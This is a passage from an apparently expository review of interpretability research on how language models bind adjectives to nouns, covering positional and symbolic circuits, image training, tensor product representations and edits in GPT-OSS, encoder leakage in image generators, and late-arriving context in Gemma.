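In the positional circuit, "green" in the question attends to "green" in the list and copies the number of its pair, 2. The answer position, which comes right after the question, copies this number from "green". Among the labels, "triangle" attends to "triangle" in the list and copies its pair number, also 2, and "C" copies the number from the "triangle" before it. The answer position then attends to the label with the same number, C. No vector ever contains both "green" and "triangle", so the two words are connected only by the number they share.

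In the colour-key circuit, attention first copies "green" to "triangle" in the list from the position before it. The "triangle" among the labels attends to the listed "triangle" and copies "green" from it, and the neighbouring "C" then copies "green" from the label "triangle". The answer position copies "green" from the question and uses it to find the label that carries "green".

The shape-key circuit copies "green" onto the listed "triangle" in the same way, but does not copy the colour any further. It copies the shape from "triangle" to the "C" that follows. At "green" in the question, the circuit searches the list for a shape that carries a copy of green and copies that shape's identity to "green". It then copies "triangle" from there to the answer position, where it searches for the label that carries "triangle".

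Both symbolic circuits therefore depend on a vector at "triangle" of the form x_triangle + A x_green, the copy formula from the worked example. The colour-key circuit finds this vector by its shape and reads the colour, while the shape-key circuit finds it by its colour and reads the shape.

### How well a probe reads the colour at the shape

Only the two symbolic circuits put the colour at the shape's position in the list, where a linear probe should find it. The appendix to *Seeing to Generalize* reports the probe's accuracy in each layer, with layers numbered from 0.

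| Model | Colours | Guessing | Colour read at the listed shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, four runs | 216 | 0.5% | At most 6% in any layer |
| Image-trained, colour-key run | 216 | 0.5% | 5% in layer 0, then 94–97% |
| Image-trained, shape-key run | 8 | 12.5% | 12–24% up to layer 7, then 100% |

The shape-key run comes from a stage of training with only eight colours, so its scores before layer 8 are not far above guessing. In the colour-key run, the order in which the colour becomes readable at each position also fits the circuit. The colour is readable at the listed shape from layer 1 and at the shape among the labels from layer 3. At the label, the score reaches 47% in layer 4 and 76% in layer 5.

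The paper's main illustration, a text-only run, is weaker evidence than it appears. After layer 0, the probe read even the shape itself with at most 3% accuracy at the shape's position, so its failure to find the colour there is little evidence that the colour was absent. The probe's accuracy for the pair number was also close to chance at that position, although it was near-perfect at the question's position from layer 1. Some of the information that the model uses must therefore be in a form that a linear probe misses. Another text-only run gives clearer evidence, because the probe read the shape at its own position with at least 97% accuracy in every layer but never read the colour there with more than 4%.

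Knockout experiments support the same conclusion without relying on probes. When Buzeta and colleagues blocked attention from each listed shape to its colour, the text-only models lost between 0 and 11 percentage points of accuracy, while the final image-trained models lost between 86 and 95. The text-only models depended instead on attention from the colour in the question to the same colour in the list, and lost 84 to 97 points when it was blocked.

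The 11 final image-trained runs started from four text-only models and used three image encoders; a twelfth run failed to train properly. The knockouts sort these runs only roughly into the three circuits. Four runs fit the shape-key circuit, including all three with one of the encoders. In a fifth run, the answer position searched the list for the shape itself instead of getting it from the question. The other six needed the link from the shape among the labels to the same shape in the list, as the colour-key circuit requires. But five of these six also lost 66 to 97 points when the question's colour could not attend to the same colour in the list.

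Neither symbolic circuit includes that last link, which is the first step of the positional circuit. These five models may combine copying with some use of order, or other information may pass from the listed colour to the question. A probe at the listed shape would help show whether all five store the colour there. The workshop version of *Seeing to Generalize* repeats the knockout results where the probe results for these runs should be, so the claim that every image-trained run copies the colour rests mostly on the knockouts. The knockouts show that some information must pass from the colour's position to the shape's, but it could in principle be a tag rather than the colour itself.

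Buzeta and colleagues also tested how the models retrieve the answer, using the vector replacements that Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed to separate the positional and symbolic mechanisms. All four text-only models relied on position, though the layer where this happened varied from 5 in one run to 11 in another. The image-trained models relied mainly on the symbolic mechanism, regardless of encoder.

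### Lists longer than eight shapes

Counting and copying work equally well on the training lists, but their accuracy differs on longer ones. Buzeta and colleagues tested lists of up to 32 shapes and averaged accuracy over all lengths above eight.

| Training | Accuracy on longer lists | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | 4.0 |
| Text with noise tokens | 57.5% | 6.8 |
| Text and images | 69.5% | 3.3 |
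| Text and images, then noise tokens | 83.6% | 2.1 |

Guessing among the labels would give 11% accuracy for nine shapes and 3% for 32. The text-only models score well above that, so counting still helps somewhat beyond the eighth pair. But they have never had to represent a ninth pair, so two words that should share the number 9 may not get matching vectors.

A simpler explanation is that the models fail because words in long lists stand at unfamiliar token positions. An image takes up many positions (196 for one of the encoders), so image training could have helped by getting the model used to high position numbers. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues inserted 100 meaningless noise tokens between pairs and prevented the model from attending to them, which moved later pairs to much higher token positions without changing their order. Accuracy rose by 20 points, so unfamiliar token positions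 explain a good part of the failure, but the models still relied mostly on position.

Image training produced a higher score, but the images may not explain the whole difference between 57.5% and 69.5%. The image-trained models started from the version already trained with noise tokens, rather than the plain text-only model, so they could handle the long image inputs without repeating the gradual curriculum. Before seeing any images, they also practised a second text task, naming the shape for a given colour or the colour for a given shape. That task directly rewards connecting the two words and could encourage copying by itself.

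The 12-point gap therefore includes the effects of the second task and of additional training. It is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the two averages are independent. A model with the same extra text training but no pictures would be the right comparison. The change of mechanism is better supported than the size of the benefit, because it appeared in the knockouts of every image-trained run. However, this change could also come partly from the second task.

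The models that copied the colour also became less accurate on longer inputs. One likely reason is that more labels compete for attention. Suppose the attention score from the answer position is 4 higher for the right label than for each wrong one. With eight labels, the seven wrong ones together get 7 × e^(−4) = 0.13 times the attention weight of the right one. With 32 labels, the 31 wrong ones together get 0.57 times its weight. The same head then returns a much less certain answer, even though every colour is on the right shape. The later noise training, which added 14 points, suggests that high token positions also caused some of the remaining errors.

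### Why pictures discourage counting

In the image version of the task, a picture of the coloured shapes replaces the list, while the labels and the question remain text. Buzeta and colleagues used an image encoder that other researchers had trained, and left it unchanged. The encoder divides the picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A small network then converts these into vectors that the transformer can process like tokens.

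Buzeta and colleagues argue that counting fails here because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, so its location doesn't help predict the answer. This is only part of the difference, since "red circle" can also appear anywhere in a shuffled text list. But a text list has regular slots, so the third colour always belongs to the third shape, whereas a canvas has no third colour and a single shape can cover several patches. If the question were matched to one patch of the green triangle and the label to another, their patch numbers would differ, but "green" and "triangle" would still identify the right object. The argument is strongest if all the shapes share one canvas. The paper's formal definition of the task gives each shape its own image, and a model could count images in a sequence.

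Pictures may also encourage copying because the encoder has already done some of the binding. A patch in the middle of a green triangle is green, and the encoder adds information from the surrounding patches, so a single vector can contain both the colour and the shape before it reaches the transformer. The transformer then only has to learn to search for these combined vectors. When it returns to text, it can reuse this search if it first copies the colour into the shape word's vector. None of the experiments isolates this effect, but the conference abstract of *Seeing to Generalize* attributes the change to "other encoder-level inductive biases" as well as to the free placement of shapes, which was the only cause named in the original abstract.

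The models kept copying when text was added back to their training data. After the image stage, they trained on a mixture of 80% text and 20% images, and then on text alone to learn the full set of colours and shapes. Counting would again have been enough for those short lists, but copying already gave the right answers, so there was little error for training to correct. The same logic would also explain why the text-only models never stopped counting. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that text with artificial shifts in position might have the same effect as pictures, but they did not test this.

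### The Qwen models

The study began with an unexplained result in much larger models. The vision versions of the Qwen models, which have had further training on images, were better than the text-only versions at finding information in long texts. In one test, a text describes up to 400 people, giving the foods each person likes and the city each lives in, and the model must name the city of the person who likes, say, oranges.

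Buzeta and colleagues also measured how much each model relied on the symbolic mechanism compared with the positional one, in the layer where replacing the vector had the largest effect. For this they used the binding tasks of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, so neither measure involves adjectives. All the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy, text-only | Accuracy, vision | Symbolic/positional, text-only | Symbolic/positional, vision |
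|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 30.6% | 30.8% | 1.383 | 1.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 34.5% | 39.9% | 1.218 | 1.282 |
| Qwen 3 | 48.2% | 63.5% | 1.819 | 2.463 |

The ratio is higher in every vision version, and an abstract for a later workshop version of *Seeing to Generalize* reports a similar shift in a fourth family, InternLM 3. But the ratios of the text-only models are already above 1, so the symbolic mechanism was the stronger of the two before any training on images. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of these models as reliant on positional heuristics. The small text-only transformer changed from almost purely positional to mainly symbolic, whereas the Qwen models started with a mixture that already favoured content and shifted further towards it.

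The size of the shift also does not predict the improvement. Qwen 2's ratio rose by 0.116 and its accuracy hardly changed, whereas Qwen 2.5's ratio rose by only 0.064 and its accuracy by 5.4 points. Both increases were large only in Qwen 3. Text-only Qwen 3 also has a higher ratio than the vision versions of Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, so whatever changed between generations affected the ratio at least as much as images did. The results are compatible with Buzeta and colleagues' explanation but do not establish it, because there are only three pairs of models and the vision versions differ from their partners in more than training on images.

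The evidence closest to adjectives comes from linear probes that Buzeta and colleagues trained to read one of eight colours at the shape's position in Qwen models. Accuracy was consistently higher in the vision versions than in the text-only ones. It rose first at the listed shape and later at the same shape among the labels, which fits the colour-key circuit. The researchers did not run knockouts, which would have required too much computation at this scale, so it is unknown whether the models use the colour at that position. The text-only versions may do more than count despite their lower scores, because a linear probe can miss information a model uses, as happened in the small transformer.

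### What a rigid list leaves out

The lists in this task favour counting more than ordinary English does, because every shape has exactly one colour and nothing comes between the pairs. In ordinary text, some nouns have no adjective, so the nth adjective may not belong to the nth noun. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that such irregularity explains why models trained on natural text use a mixture of mechanisms. Adding noise tokens made the models slightly more symbolic, but this supports the explanation only modestly, because the tokens changed only the spacing and the nth colour still belonged to the nth shape.

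In training, the small transformer also got no benefit from having "green" at "triangle" until the final question, because the next token in the list was random. But a language model has to predict the word after "marinated lamb", and having "marinated" at "lamb" helps immediately. This is a reason to expect more copying in text-only language models than in the text-only transformer, and it agrees with the Pythia results, where the noun's vector changed with its modifier in models trained without images.

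Text alone can also teach a small transformer to bind by content if the shortcuts fail during training. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained one on short programs in which a variable holds either a number or the value of another variable. To find a variable's value, the model had to follow a chain of up to four steps and ignore other chains in the same program. It first guessed numbers at random, then relied on a shallow rule that favoured early assignments, and finally learned to follow the chains systematically. In the colour task, by contrast, counting already gave perfect answers on lists of up to eight shapes, so the text-only model had no errors left from which to learn another method.

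Even in the image-trained models, "symbolic" describes how they find the answer and may not describe how the colour gets onto the shape. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) defines "positional" and "symbolic" for single attention heads. If someone rearranges the input tokens, a positional head keeps attending to the same places, whereas a symbolic head follows the tokens to their new places. The paper proves that no head can be both, and that each kind has tasks it cannot do. By this definition a previous-token head is positional, and one such head would be enough to copy "green" onto "triangle", because the colour is always one token back.

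*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) applies these definitions to a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer, then tests the resulting predictions in real models with many heads. The same approach could show which kind of head copies the colour in the colour task.

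## Moving an adjective to another noun inside GPT-OSS

If a model records that "polite" describes the tourists, an experimenter who finds that record should be able to change it so that "polite" describes someone else. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, did this in GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. After they edited its vectors for "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model nearly always answered as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". They derived the edits from the tensor product representation, a formula that Smolensky proposed in 1990.

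### Multiplying words by places

A tensor product representation describes a phrase as a set of fillers (here, words), each paired with a role, which is the word's place in the structure. Each filler and each role has a vector. The tensor product of a filler vector and a role vector is a matrix with a row for each filler entry and a column for each role entry, and each cell contains the product of those two entries. The sum of these matrices represents the phrase.

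A plain sum of word vectors is the same for "chocolate milk" and "milk chocolate". In this example, "chocolate" is (2, 1), "milk" is (0, 3), the modifier role is (1, 0) and the noun role is (1, 1). The product of "chocolate" and the modifier role is a matrix with the rows (2 × 1, 2 × 0) and (1 × 1, 1 × 0), or (2, 0) and (1, 0). The table gives each matrix row by row.

| Phrase | Word in the modifier role | Word in the noun role | Sum |
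|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate milk | (2, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 0), (3, 3) | (2, 0), (4, 3) |
| Milk chocolate | (0, 0), (3, 0) | (2, 2), (1, 1) | (2, 2), (4, 1) |

The plain sum is (2, 4) for both phrases, but the two matrices differ. Subtracting the second entry from the first in each row recovers the modifier from either matrix. "Chocolate milk" gives (2 − 0, 4 − 3) = (2, 1), the vector for "chocolate", and "milk chocolate" gives (0, 3), the vector for "milk". The subtraction works because it turns the modifier role into 1 and the noun role into 0. This step, called unbinding, is exact whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

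A transformer stores vectors instead of matrices, so McCoy and colleagues use a matrix W to convert the sum into a vector of the right length, and then add a constant vector b:

vector = W(f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + …) + b

Here f stands for a filler, r for its role and ⊗ for the tensor product. For any one role, the result depends linearly on the filler, so W(f ⊗ r) can be written as M_r f, where the matrix M_r depends only on the role. The vector for "tall poet" is then

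M_modifier f_tall + M_noun f_poet + b

Apart from the constant, this is additive matrix binding, the form that an attention head produces when it copies an adjective onto a noun. A good fit could therefore come from copying, so it doesn't show that the model multiplies fillers by roles. McCoy and colleagues make no claim about how a network produces its vectors. They also point out that all the major schemes in this family are special cases of the formula. The formula can also imitate a binding ID, because if every filler and role vector has an extra entry fixed at 1, W can pick out the word plus a marker.

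### Fitting the formula to a network

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that Smolensky's original work did not address how a network could learn such representations from data. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), by McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky, introduced a method called DISCOVER to test whether trained networks learn them. The paper studied networks that read one symbol at a time, and found that standard sentence encoders of the period did not seem to learn robust representations of structure.

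One of the newer experiments uses a small network that reverses lists of letters, such as Q M Z. The researcher first chooses possible fillers and roles, such as the letters as fillers and each letter's distance from both ends of the list as its role. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's vectors. Finally, the researcher gives the formula's vector for a new list to the part of the network that writes the answer, and checks whether the whole answer is right.

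In ten such networks, the answers were right at least 99.98% of the time. Counting only from the end of the list did almost as well, which makes sense for a network that reverses the list, but counting only from the start did poorly. A wrong choice of roles can therefore fail even with many more parameters. Defining the roles by each letter's neighbours gave the formula 729 roles instead of 21, and it still did worse.

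Success shows that the formula contains what the network uses, but the formula may also contain things the network doesn't use. If a network used only the count from the end, a formula with both counts would fit just as well, because training could make the count from the start irrelevant.

### What the vector at "poet" contains

McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and predicting the output of short Python programs. In the other three, the model had to change a sentence's grammar by either making it passive, putting it in the present tense or turning it into a question. These sentences were about people with various occupations, and some of the nouns had adjectives, prepositional phrases or relative clauses. Each prompt, for all six tasks, contained at least one solved example.

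For each task, the researchers fitted a separate formula to each of the model's 25 layers (counting the starting vectors as a layer). In every layer, they then replaced the vectors at each position of the sentence, and at the formatting tokens after it, with the output of that layer's formula. They left the instructions' vectors unchanged. GPT-OSS had to write its answer from these replacements.

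They compared five assumptions about what each vector contains. In "The tall poet helped the spy", the vector at "poet" would contain the following:

| Roles based on | Words included | Contents at "poet" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All so far | "The", "tall" and "poet" in the same role |
| Word order | Own word | "Poet" as the third word |
| Word order | All so far | All three words, each with its place in the text so far |
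| Sentence structure | Own word | "Poet" as the subject noun |
| Sentence structure | All so far | All three words, each with a role for a pair of places |

In the last scheme, a role combines the place of the earlier word with the place of the word whose vector contains it. "Tall" enters the vector at "poet" in the role "subject adjective, subject noun" and the vector at "spy" in the role "subject adjective, object noun". Each role has its own matrix M, so the formula can add a lot of "tall" at "poet" and little at "spy", or add it in a different direction. These roles were chosen partly because attention scores also depend on both the attending position and the position it attends to.

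This last scheme gave the best results in all six tasks. Its accuracy differed most from the unmodified model's in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points. Both schemes in which a token contains only itself did worse in every task, so GPT-OSS must store information about earlier words at later positions and use it.

This does not show that the noun's position stores the adjective. The researchers replaced the vectors at all positions together, so the advantage could come mainly from the verb or from the formatting tokens just before the answer. A more specific test would use a vector for "poet" that has information only about that word, and keep the information about earlier words at all other positions. If accuracy then fell, the model would need some information about earlier words at the noun's position.

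The formula also has no term for how an adjective and a noun combine, as in "small elephant". GPT-OSS can do the grammar tasks without combining their meanings, because it only has to put "tall" in the right place in its answer. The formula's good fit is therefore little evidence about adjectives whose effect depends on the noun.

### Combinations missing from the fit

The model might store "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as unrelated units, like the separate features that Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed. A good fit alone cannot rule this out, because with long enough vectors the formula can learn an independent representation for every pair of a word and a role.

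McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out of the fitting data, then tested the formula on sentences that contained them. They did not change GPT-OSS. If the pairs were unrelated units, the best strategy would be to put the leftover words in the leftover places at random, which would be right half the time with two missing pairs and a sixth of the time with three.

For every task except arithmetic, the formula did substantially better than this when several pairs were missing. With two pairs missing, accuracy was 1.00 in all three grammar tasks and 0.43 in arithmetic, in the tests the researchers used to tune the fit. As a check, they also fitted the formula to an artificial network they had built with an unrelated vector for each pair, and the formula failed completely on the missing pairs, as it should. The grammar sentences in this test had no adjectives, and the missing pairs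 all involved nouns, so the claim that "polite" also has a reusable representation is an inference from how nouns behave.

### Moving "polite" to the economists

Because the formula is a sum, an experimenter can move a word by subtracting it in its old role and adding it in its new one. At "tourists", the edit is

new vector = old vector − M_old f_polite + M_new f_polite

The old role is "object adjective, object noun" and the new one is "subject adjective, object noun". The method adds only the difference given by the formula to the model's vector, whereas activation patching replaces the whole vector. Soulos and colleagues introduced this technique in an earlier study as "constituent surgery".

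McCoy and colleagues made such edits in every layer and at every position whose contents should change under their scheme. In the target sentence, "polite" comes before "economists", so the vector at "economists" should also contain information about "polite", which the causal mask had kept out in the original sentence.

The table gives the results for moving a modifier from the object to the subject in the present-tense task.

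| Modifier moved | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adjective | 0.980 |
| Prepositional phrase | 0.892 |
| Relative clause | 0.958 |

Each kind of edit had 100 test examples, so the results for adjectives and relative clauses differed by only about two sentences. When a relative clause such as "who helps the doctor" moves from a singular noun to a plural one, "helps" has to become "help". GPT-OSS made this change, so the edit affected more than word order.

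Accuracy averaged 90.3% across 31 kinds of edit in all six tasks. Exchanging two numbers in an arithmetic problem worked in 97.8% of cases, and moving a letter from one Python list to another worked in 95.0%. McCoy and colleagues take the remaining errors as a sign that the model follows symbolic structure only approximately. But a model that follows it exactly would also make errors if the fitted formula were slightly wrong, so the errors don't show whether the structure is approximate.

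GPT-OSS uses position only when it computes queries and keys, so it has no built-in position vector that the edits could have changed. The model must have learned to write the information that the edits changed. The experiment does not identify which attention heads write this information or which ones read it later.

### Editing one position or all of them

McCoy and colleagues repeated the edits at the target word alone to find out whether the traces at other positions matter. Suppose they want to change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet." The complete edit changes the vectors at "spy" and every later token, including the full stop, because the scheme assumes each contains a trace of "spy". The local edit changes only the vectors at "spy".

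The local edit worked almost as well as the complete one for changing a word, but much less well for moving a word to another place in the structure. McCoy and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at its own position and spreads information about structure over many positions.

In "the polite tourists", a local edit that turns "polite" into "clever" doesn't change any trace of "polite" at "tourists". If the model then writes "clever", it takes the word mainly from the adjective's position, as GPT-2 Medium does with colours. A copy at the noun may still exist, but it doesn't determine which adjective appears in the answer, though it could help determine where the adjective goes. When a local edit relabels "polite" as the adjective of the subject, "economists", the model has contradictory information, because "tourists" still has a trace of its own adjective and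 "economists" has none.

This interpretation depends on the other vectors keeping their old contents. If the model recomputes them after the edit, attention will carry the new word to later positions, so the success of a local edit is weaker evidence of where the word is stored. Recomputation could also explain why local moves fail. "Polite" still comes directly before "tourists" in the input, so a previous-token head would keep connecting them whatever role the edit gave the adjective.

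The comparison also includes only edits at one position and edits at every position. Editing just the two nouns would better test whether their vectors contain the binding. If that edit moved "polite" to the economists, changing the nouns would be enough to move the adjective; otherwise, the verb, the later tokens or the adjective itself would have to be involved.

### Sentence structure or word order

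Moving "polite" to the economists changes both the noun it describes and its place in the word order. The change in word order could matter because, in the grammar tasks, the word-order scheme that included all earlier words did nearly as well as the structural scheme. The structural scheme also had slightly more roles to fit, with 1,130 versus 993 in two of the three tasks.

To separate the two explanations, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as these:

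- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognized the librarian.
- The dancer recognized the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" from the tutor to the librarian shifts it from the fifth position to the eighth. But the librarian is the object of the first sentence and part of the phrase describing the tutor in the second. The researchers applied each sentence's edit to the other sentence. If the edits changed only word order, they should be interchangeable.

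The test covered sentences with prepositional phrases and sentences with relative clauses, and moved the adjective in both directions. Each cell gives two accuracies. The first is for the sentence whose subject has the extra phrase or clause, and the second is for the sentence whose object has it.

| Task | Extra material | Adjective moves | Own edit | Other sentence's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
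| Passive | Prepositional phrase | Later | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Passive | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| Passive | Relative clause | Later | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.03 |
| Passive | Relative clause | Earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.53, 0.07 |
| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | Later | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.07 |
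| Present tense | Relative clause | Later | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.04, 0.38 |
| Present tense | Relative clause | Earlier | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.39, 0.61 |

The wrong edit almost never worked with prepositional phrases, so word order alone cannot explain the results, but it worked up to 61% of the time with relative clauses. The model may represent the two structures in similar ways, or it may mix structure with word order, a possibility McCoy and colleagues raise when discussing how to choose test sentences.

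The result also goes against the simplest version of copying, in which GPT-OSS only copies each adjective onto the next noun, through the same matrix A every time. If that were true, both edits would remove A x_popular from "tutor" and add it to "librarian", so either edit would work in either sentence. The edits usually failed when exchanged, so the model must also use information about the grammatical place of the adjective or its noun. It could store this information alongside a copy of the adjective, or the form of the copy could depend on the noun's place.

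### What full stops contain

The vectors at full stops gave a different result. A full stop is the first position where a text-generating model can have information about the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues took these vectors from seven models, including GPT-OSS, and trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the sentence from a single vector. They then gave this transformer the formula's approximations of those vectors.

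For sentences with varied structures, roles based on word order fitted substantially better than roles based on grammar, even when the researchers trained the separate transformer to write out the sentence's grammatical analysis. The full stop's vector therefore seems to store the sentence mainly as words in order. A later component could still work out that "polite" describes the tourists without the vector encoding that connection, because English puts the adjective just before its noun.

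In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the transformer reconstructed 96% of the sentences exactly from the formula's approximations, compared with 71% from the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model's own vectors follow the structure with some noise, which the formula removes. Because the transformer is separate from the language models, the experiment does not show that they use the information stored at the full stop.

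McCoy and colleagues suggest that other tokens may contain more grammatical information, which would fit the results of the grammar tasks. The prompts may also have made a difference. In the grammar tasks, an instruction such as "Passivize the following sentence" came before the sentence, so GPT-OSS could compute information needed for the change while processing the sentence. The full-stop experiment had no such instruction. The edits that moved "polite" may therefore depend partly on grammatical information that GPT-OSS records when a task requires it. Repeating them with an ordinary question, such as "Who was polite?", would test whether GPT-OSS records the same information without an instruction to change the grammar. The fits and edits for all six tasks took more than 3,000 hours of GPU time, so they cover only one model.

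## Modifiers that reach the wrong noun or arrive too late

McCoy and colleagues moved "polite" to another noun on purpose. Models also mix up modifiers without any intervention, as GPT-2 Medium does when it gives one object's colour for another. We cannot tell from the wrong answer alone where the process failed. Suppose a model has read "red square and blue circle" and says that the circle is red. "Red" may have leaked into the vector at "circle" and outweighed "blue" there, or "blue" may have reached that vector only after the question's positions had finished reading from it. The vector may also have been correct, with something else swaying the output, such as a habitual association between words.

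Replacing the vector at "circle" can help separate these causes. A vector computed from "blue circle" on its own should correct the answer if the original vector had the wrong content or got the right content too late, but it should change little if the original was already correct. Moving the model's own vector from a later layer to an earlier one should help only if the right content arrived too late, because any "red" that leaked in would move with it.

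### Wrong content in the noun's vector

The most direct evidence of wrong content comes from programs that turn text into images. A text encoder converts the prompt into one vector per token, and a separate image model draws a picture from them. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) used the image model to find out what the encoder had stored at each token. They encoded a whole prompt, kept the vectors of one word or phrase, and replaced all the others with vectors for meaningless padding tokens. They then used Qwen2-VL, a model that can interpret images, to assess what the resulting pictures showed.

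In an image generator, a single token can carry a whole word or fixed phrase. The encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector at "lic" produces a pelican. Across 1,053 prompts for the image generator FLUX-schnell, 89% of words and phrases had at least one token that was sufficient by itself, and most had only one or two such tokens. Removing the other tokens did little harm and even reduced the share of pictures that failed to match the prompt from 16.5% to 13.0%.

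The researchers then tested whether one item's vectors contain information about another item. They drew one picture from an item's vectors in the full prompt and another from the same item encoded alone. If another item from the prompt appeared only in the full-prompt picture, information about it must have reached the original item during encoding. This happened in 10.7% of 15,950 pairs of items, or 6.5% when pairs that belong together, such as "old" and "man", were excluded. Both figures are approximate, because Qwen2-VL agreed with human judges in only 81% of the cases they checked for this task.

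In "a green dog", the vector at "dog" produced no green in the image. This is weak evidence against copying, because FLUX-schnell uses only the encoder half of the T5 model, which does not generate text and has no causal mask. The image model can also get the colour directly from "green", so the encoder has little need to copy it to "dog". If T5 did store the colour at "dog", but in a direction that the image model doesn't use, the image would not show it.

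The image generator SANA, whose encoder is a text-generating Gemma model with a causal mask, gave a different result, with information moving between items in 17.5% of pairs. In "a black baseball hat with a flame decal on it", "black baseball" affected the vector at "hat" and "flame" affected the one at "decal", but not the other way round. This is only one example, but it is what we would expect if Gemma copies modifiers onto the nouns after them.

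Information can also reach a word it does not describe. Given "bats fly around a baseball stadium", the image model draws baseball bats, although "baseball" describes the stadium. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts in which a word had one clearly intended meaning but the picture showed another. In 93% of them, the word's vectors from the full prompt already produced the wrong meaning, while vectors from a short phrase such as "bats fly" produced the right one. The mistake therefore happened in the encoder, before the image model started drawing. The researchers selected these prompts because they cause errors, so the 93% does not measure how common such errors are.

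To test whether the contaminated vectors cause the errors, they replaced those vectors with the ones from the short phrase, which kept the word's own modifiers, as in "standing zebra", and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that still led to a wrong meaning, and the result for RAG-Diffusion, a method that confines each item to its own part of the picture.

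| Image generator | No change | RAG-Diffusion | Clean vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-dev | 79% | 39% | 20% |
| FLUX-schnell | 94% | 43% | 14% |

The repair works because someone has already decided which words belong together. "Zebra" should keep "standing" but lose any influence from "city bus station" later in the prompt, which had made the model draw a zebra crossing. The encoder has to make this choice by itself, by giving "standing" a much higher attention score than "bus". The difference between the two scores determines how much the wrong word affects "zebra".

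Without a causal mask, "baseball" can change "bats" even though it comes later. Kaplan and colleagues also tested Nano-Banana, a Google model whose vectors outsiders cannot inspect. They replaced the misleading word, for example changing "baseball stadium" to "football stadium", and counted a case as leakage when only the changed prompt produced the intended meaning. The leakage rate was 26% overall but 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading one. A causal mask would produce this kind of imbalance, but the pictures alone cannot confirm that a mask is the cause.

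A vector that contains information belonging elsewhere does not always cause errors. Bogdan and Lindsey found a second copy of a character's trait in Qwen3-32B, but it does not make the model mix up who has which trait, probably because it lies in largely separate directions. In the "bats" example, by contrast, the leaked information changes the meaning of the word, and later components cannot easily remove it.

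### Racing against the layers

*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) examines errors in which the right context arrives too late. In one example, a man goes fishing and walks over to the bank. When asked whether he can make an ATM transaction there, a model may answer yes because it has not yet resolved "bank" to mean a riverbank.

The model processes all positions in parallel, one layer at a time, so in layer 10 the question's positions read the vector at "bank" as it stood after layer 9. If information about fishing reaches "bank" only in layer 25, the question's positions can read it only in later layers, when the answer may already be determined. Moving the question further from "bank" does not help, because a later token still reads the same early version of "bank" in layer 10. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, since the result depends on which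 of two parallel processes finishes first.

The main experiments used gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model that Google trained to follow instructions. A typical prompt contains the cue "I am holding a fishing rod", then "I see a bank", then a question. The question is either "Is it a geographical feature?" or "Is it a financial institution?" The model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly, so always answering "yes" scores zero and guessing at random scores 25%.

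Lepori and colleagues tested 20 ambiguous words, countries whose capitals were renamed in the prompt, and professions whose holders were described there as somebody's grandmother or grandfather. They made the task harder by adding up to five unrelated sentences, called distractors, before or after the cue. The model was close to perfect without distractors, but its accuracy fell sharply as their number grew.

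The researchers chose the conditions where accuracy was closest to 50% so they could detect both improvements and losses. These conditions had three distractors for ambiguous words (50.0% accuracy) and one for capitals (49.0%). The professions were easier, and accuracy in their closest condition was 85.0%.

### When the context stops mattering

Measurements suggest that gemma-2-9b-it determines its answer about halfway through its layers. In the middle layers, the question's positions attend most to the noun. Lepori and colleagues also converted the vector at the final position into word scores after every layer, a technique called the logit lens. Until around layer 20, near the middle of the model, the scores for "yes" and "no" looked the same whether the final answer would be right or wrong.

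For the third measurement, an ablation, the researchers prevented all other tokens from attending to the cue in blocks of five layers. Accuracy fell when they did this in the early layers but hardly changed when they did it after about the midpoint. Blocking attention to the distractors raised accuracy, again only in the first half of the layers.

This ablation shows when the model uses the cue but not how. It also stops the question's tokens from attending directly to "I am holding a fishing rod", so the drop in accuracy does not prove that the information travels through "bank".

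Lepori and colleagues tested the noun itself by taking its vector from different layers and inserting it into a new prompt that made the model describe the word. When the original prompt contained a cue about ribbons, the model described "bow" as a bow and arrow using the vectors from layers 0 and 6, and as a decorative knot using the vector from layer 8. Distractors delayed this change. When the model went on to answer a prompt wrongly, the noun was also less likely to reach the right meaning at any layer tested, so some of these failures occur because the context is missing rather than late.

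### Giving the noun a head start

The second half of the study tries to repair the errors by changing the noun's vector. In cross-patching, the researchers took this vector from a prompt without distractors and inserted it at the same layer of the prompt with distractors. Accuracy rose in all three datasets, so a poor vector at the noun does cause some of the wrong answers. But cross-patching resembles the clean replacement in *Follow the Flow*, and it would help whether the original vector was late or contaminated, so the improvement doesn't show which problem caused the errors.

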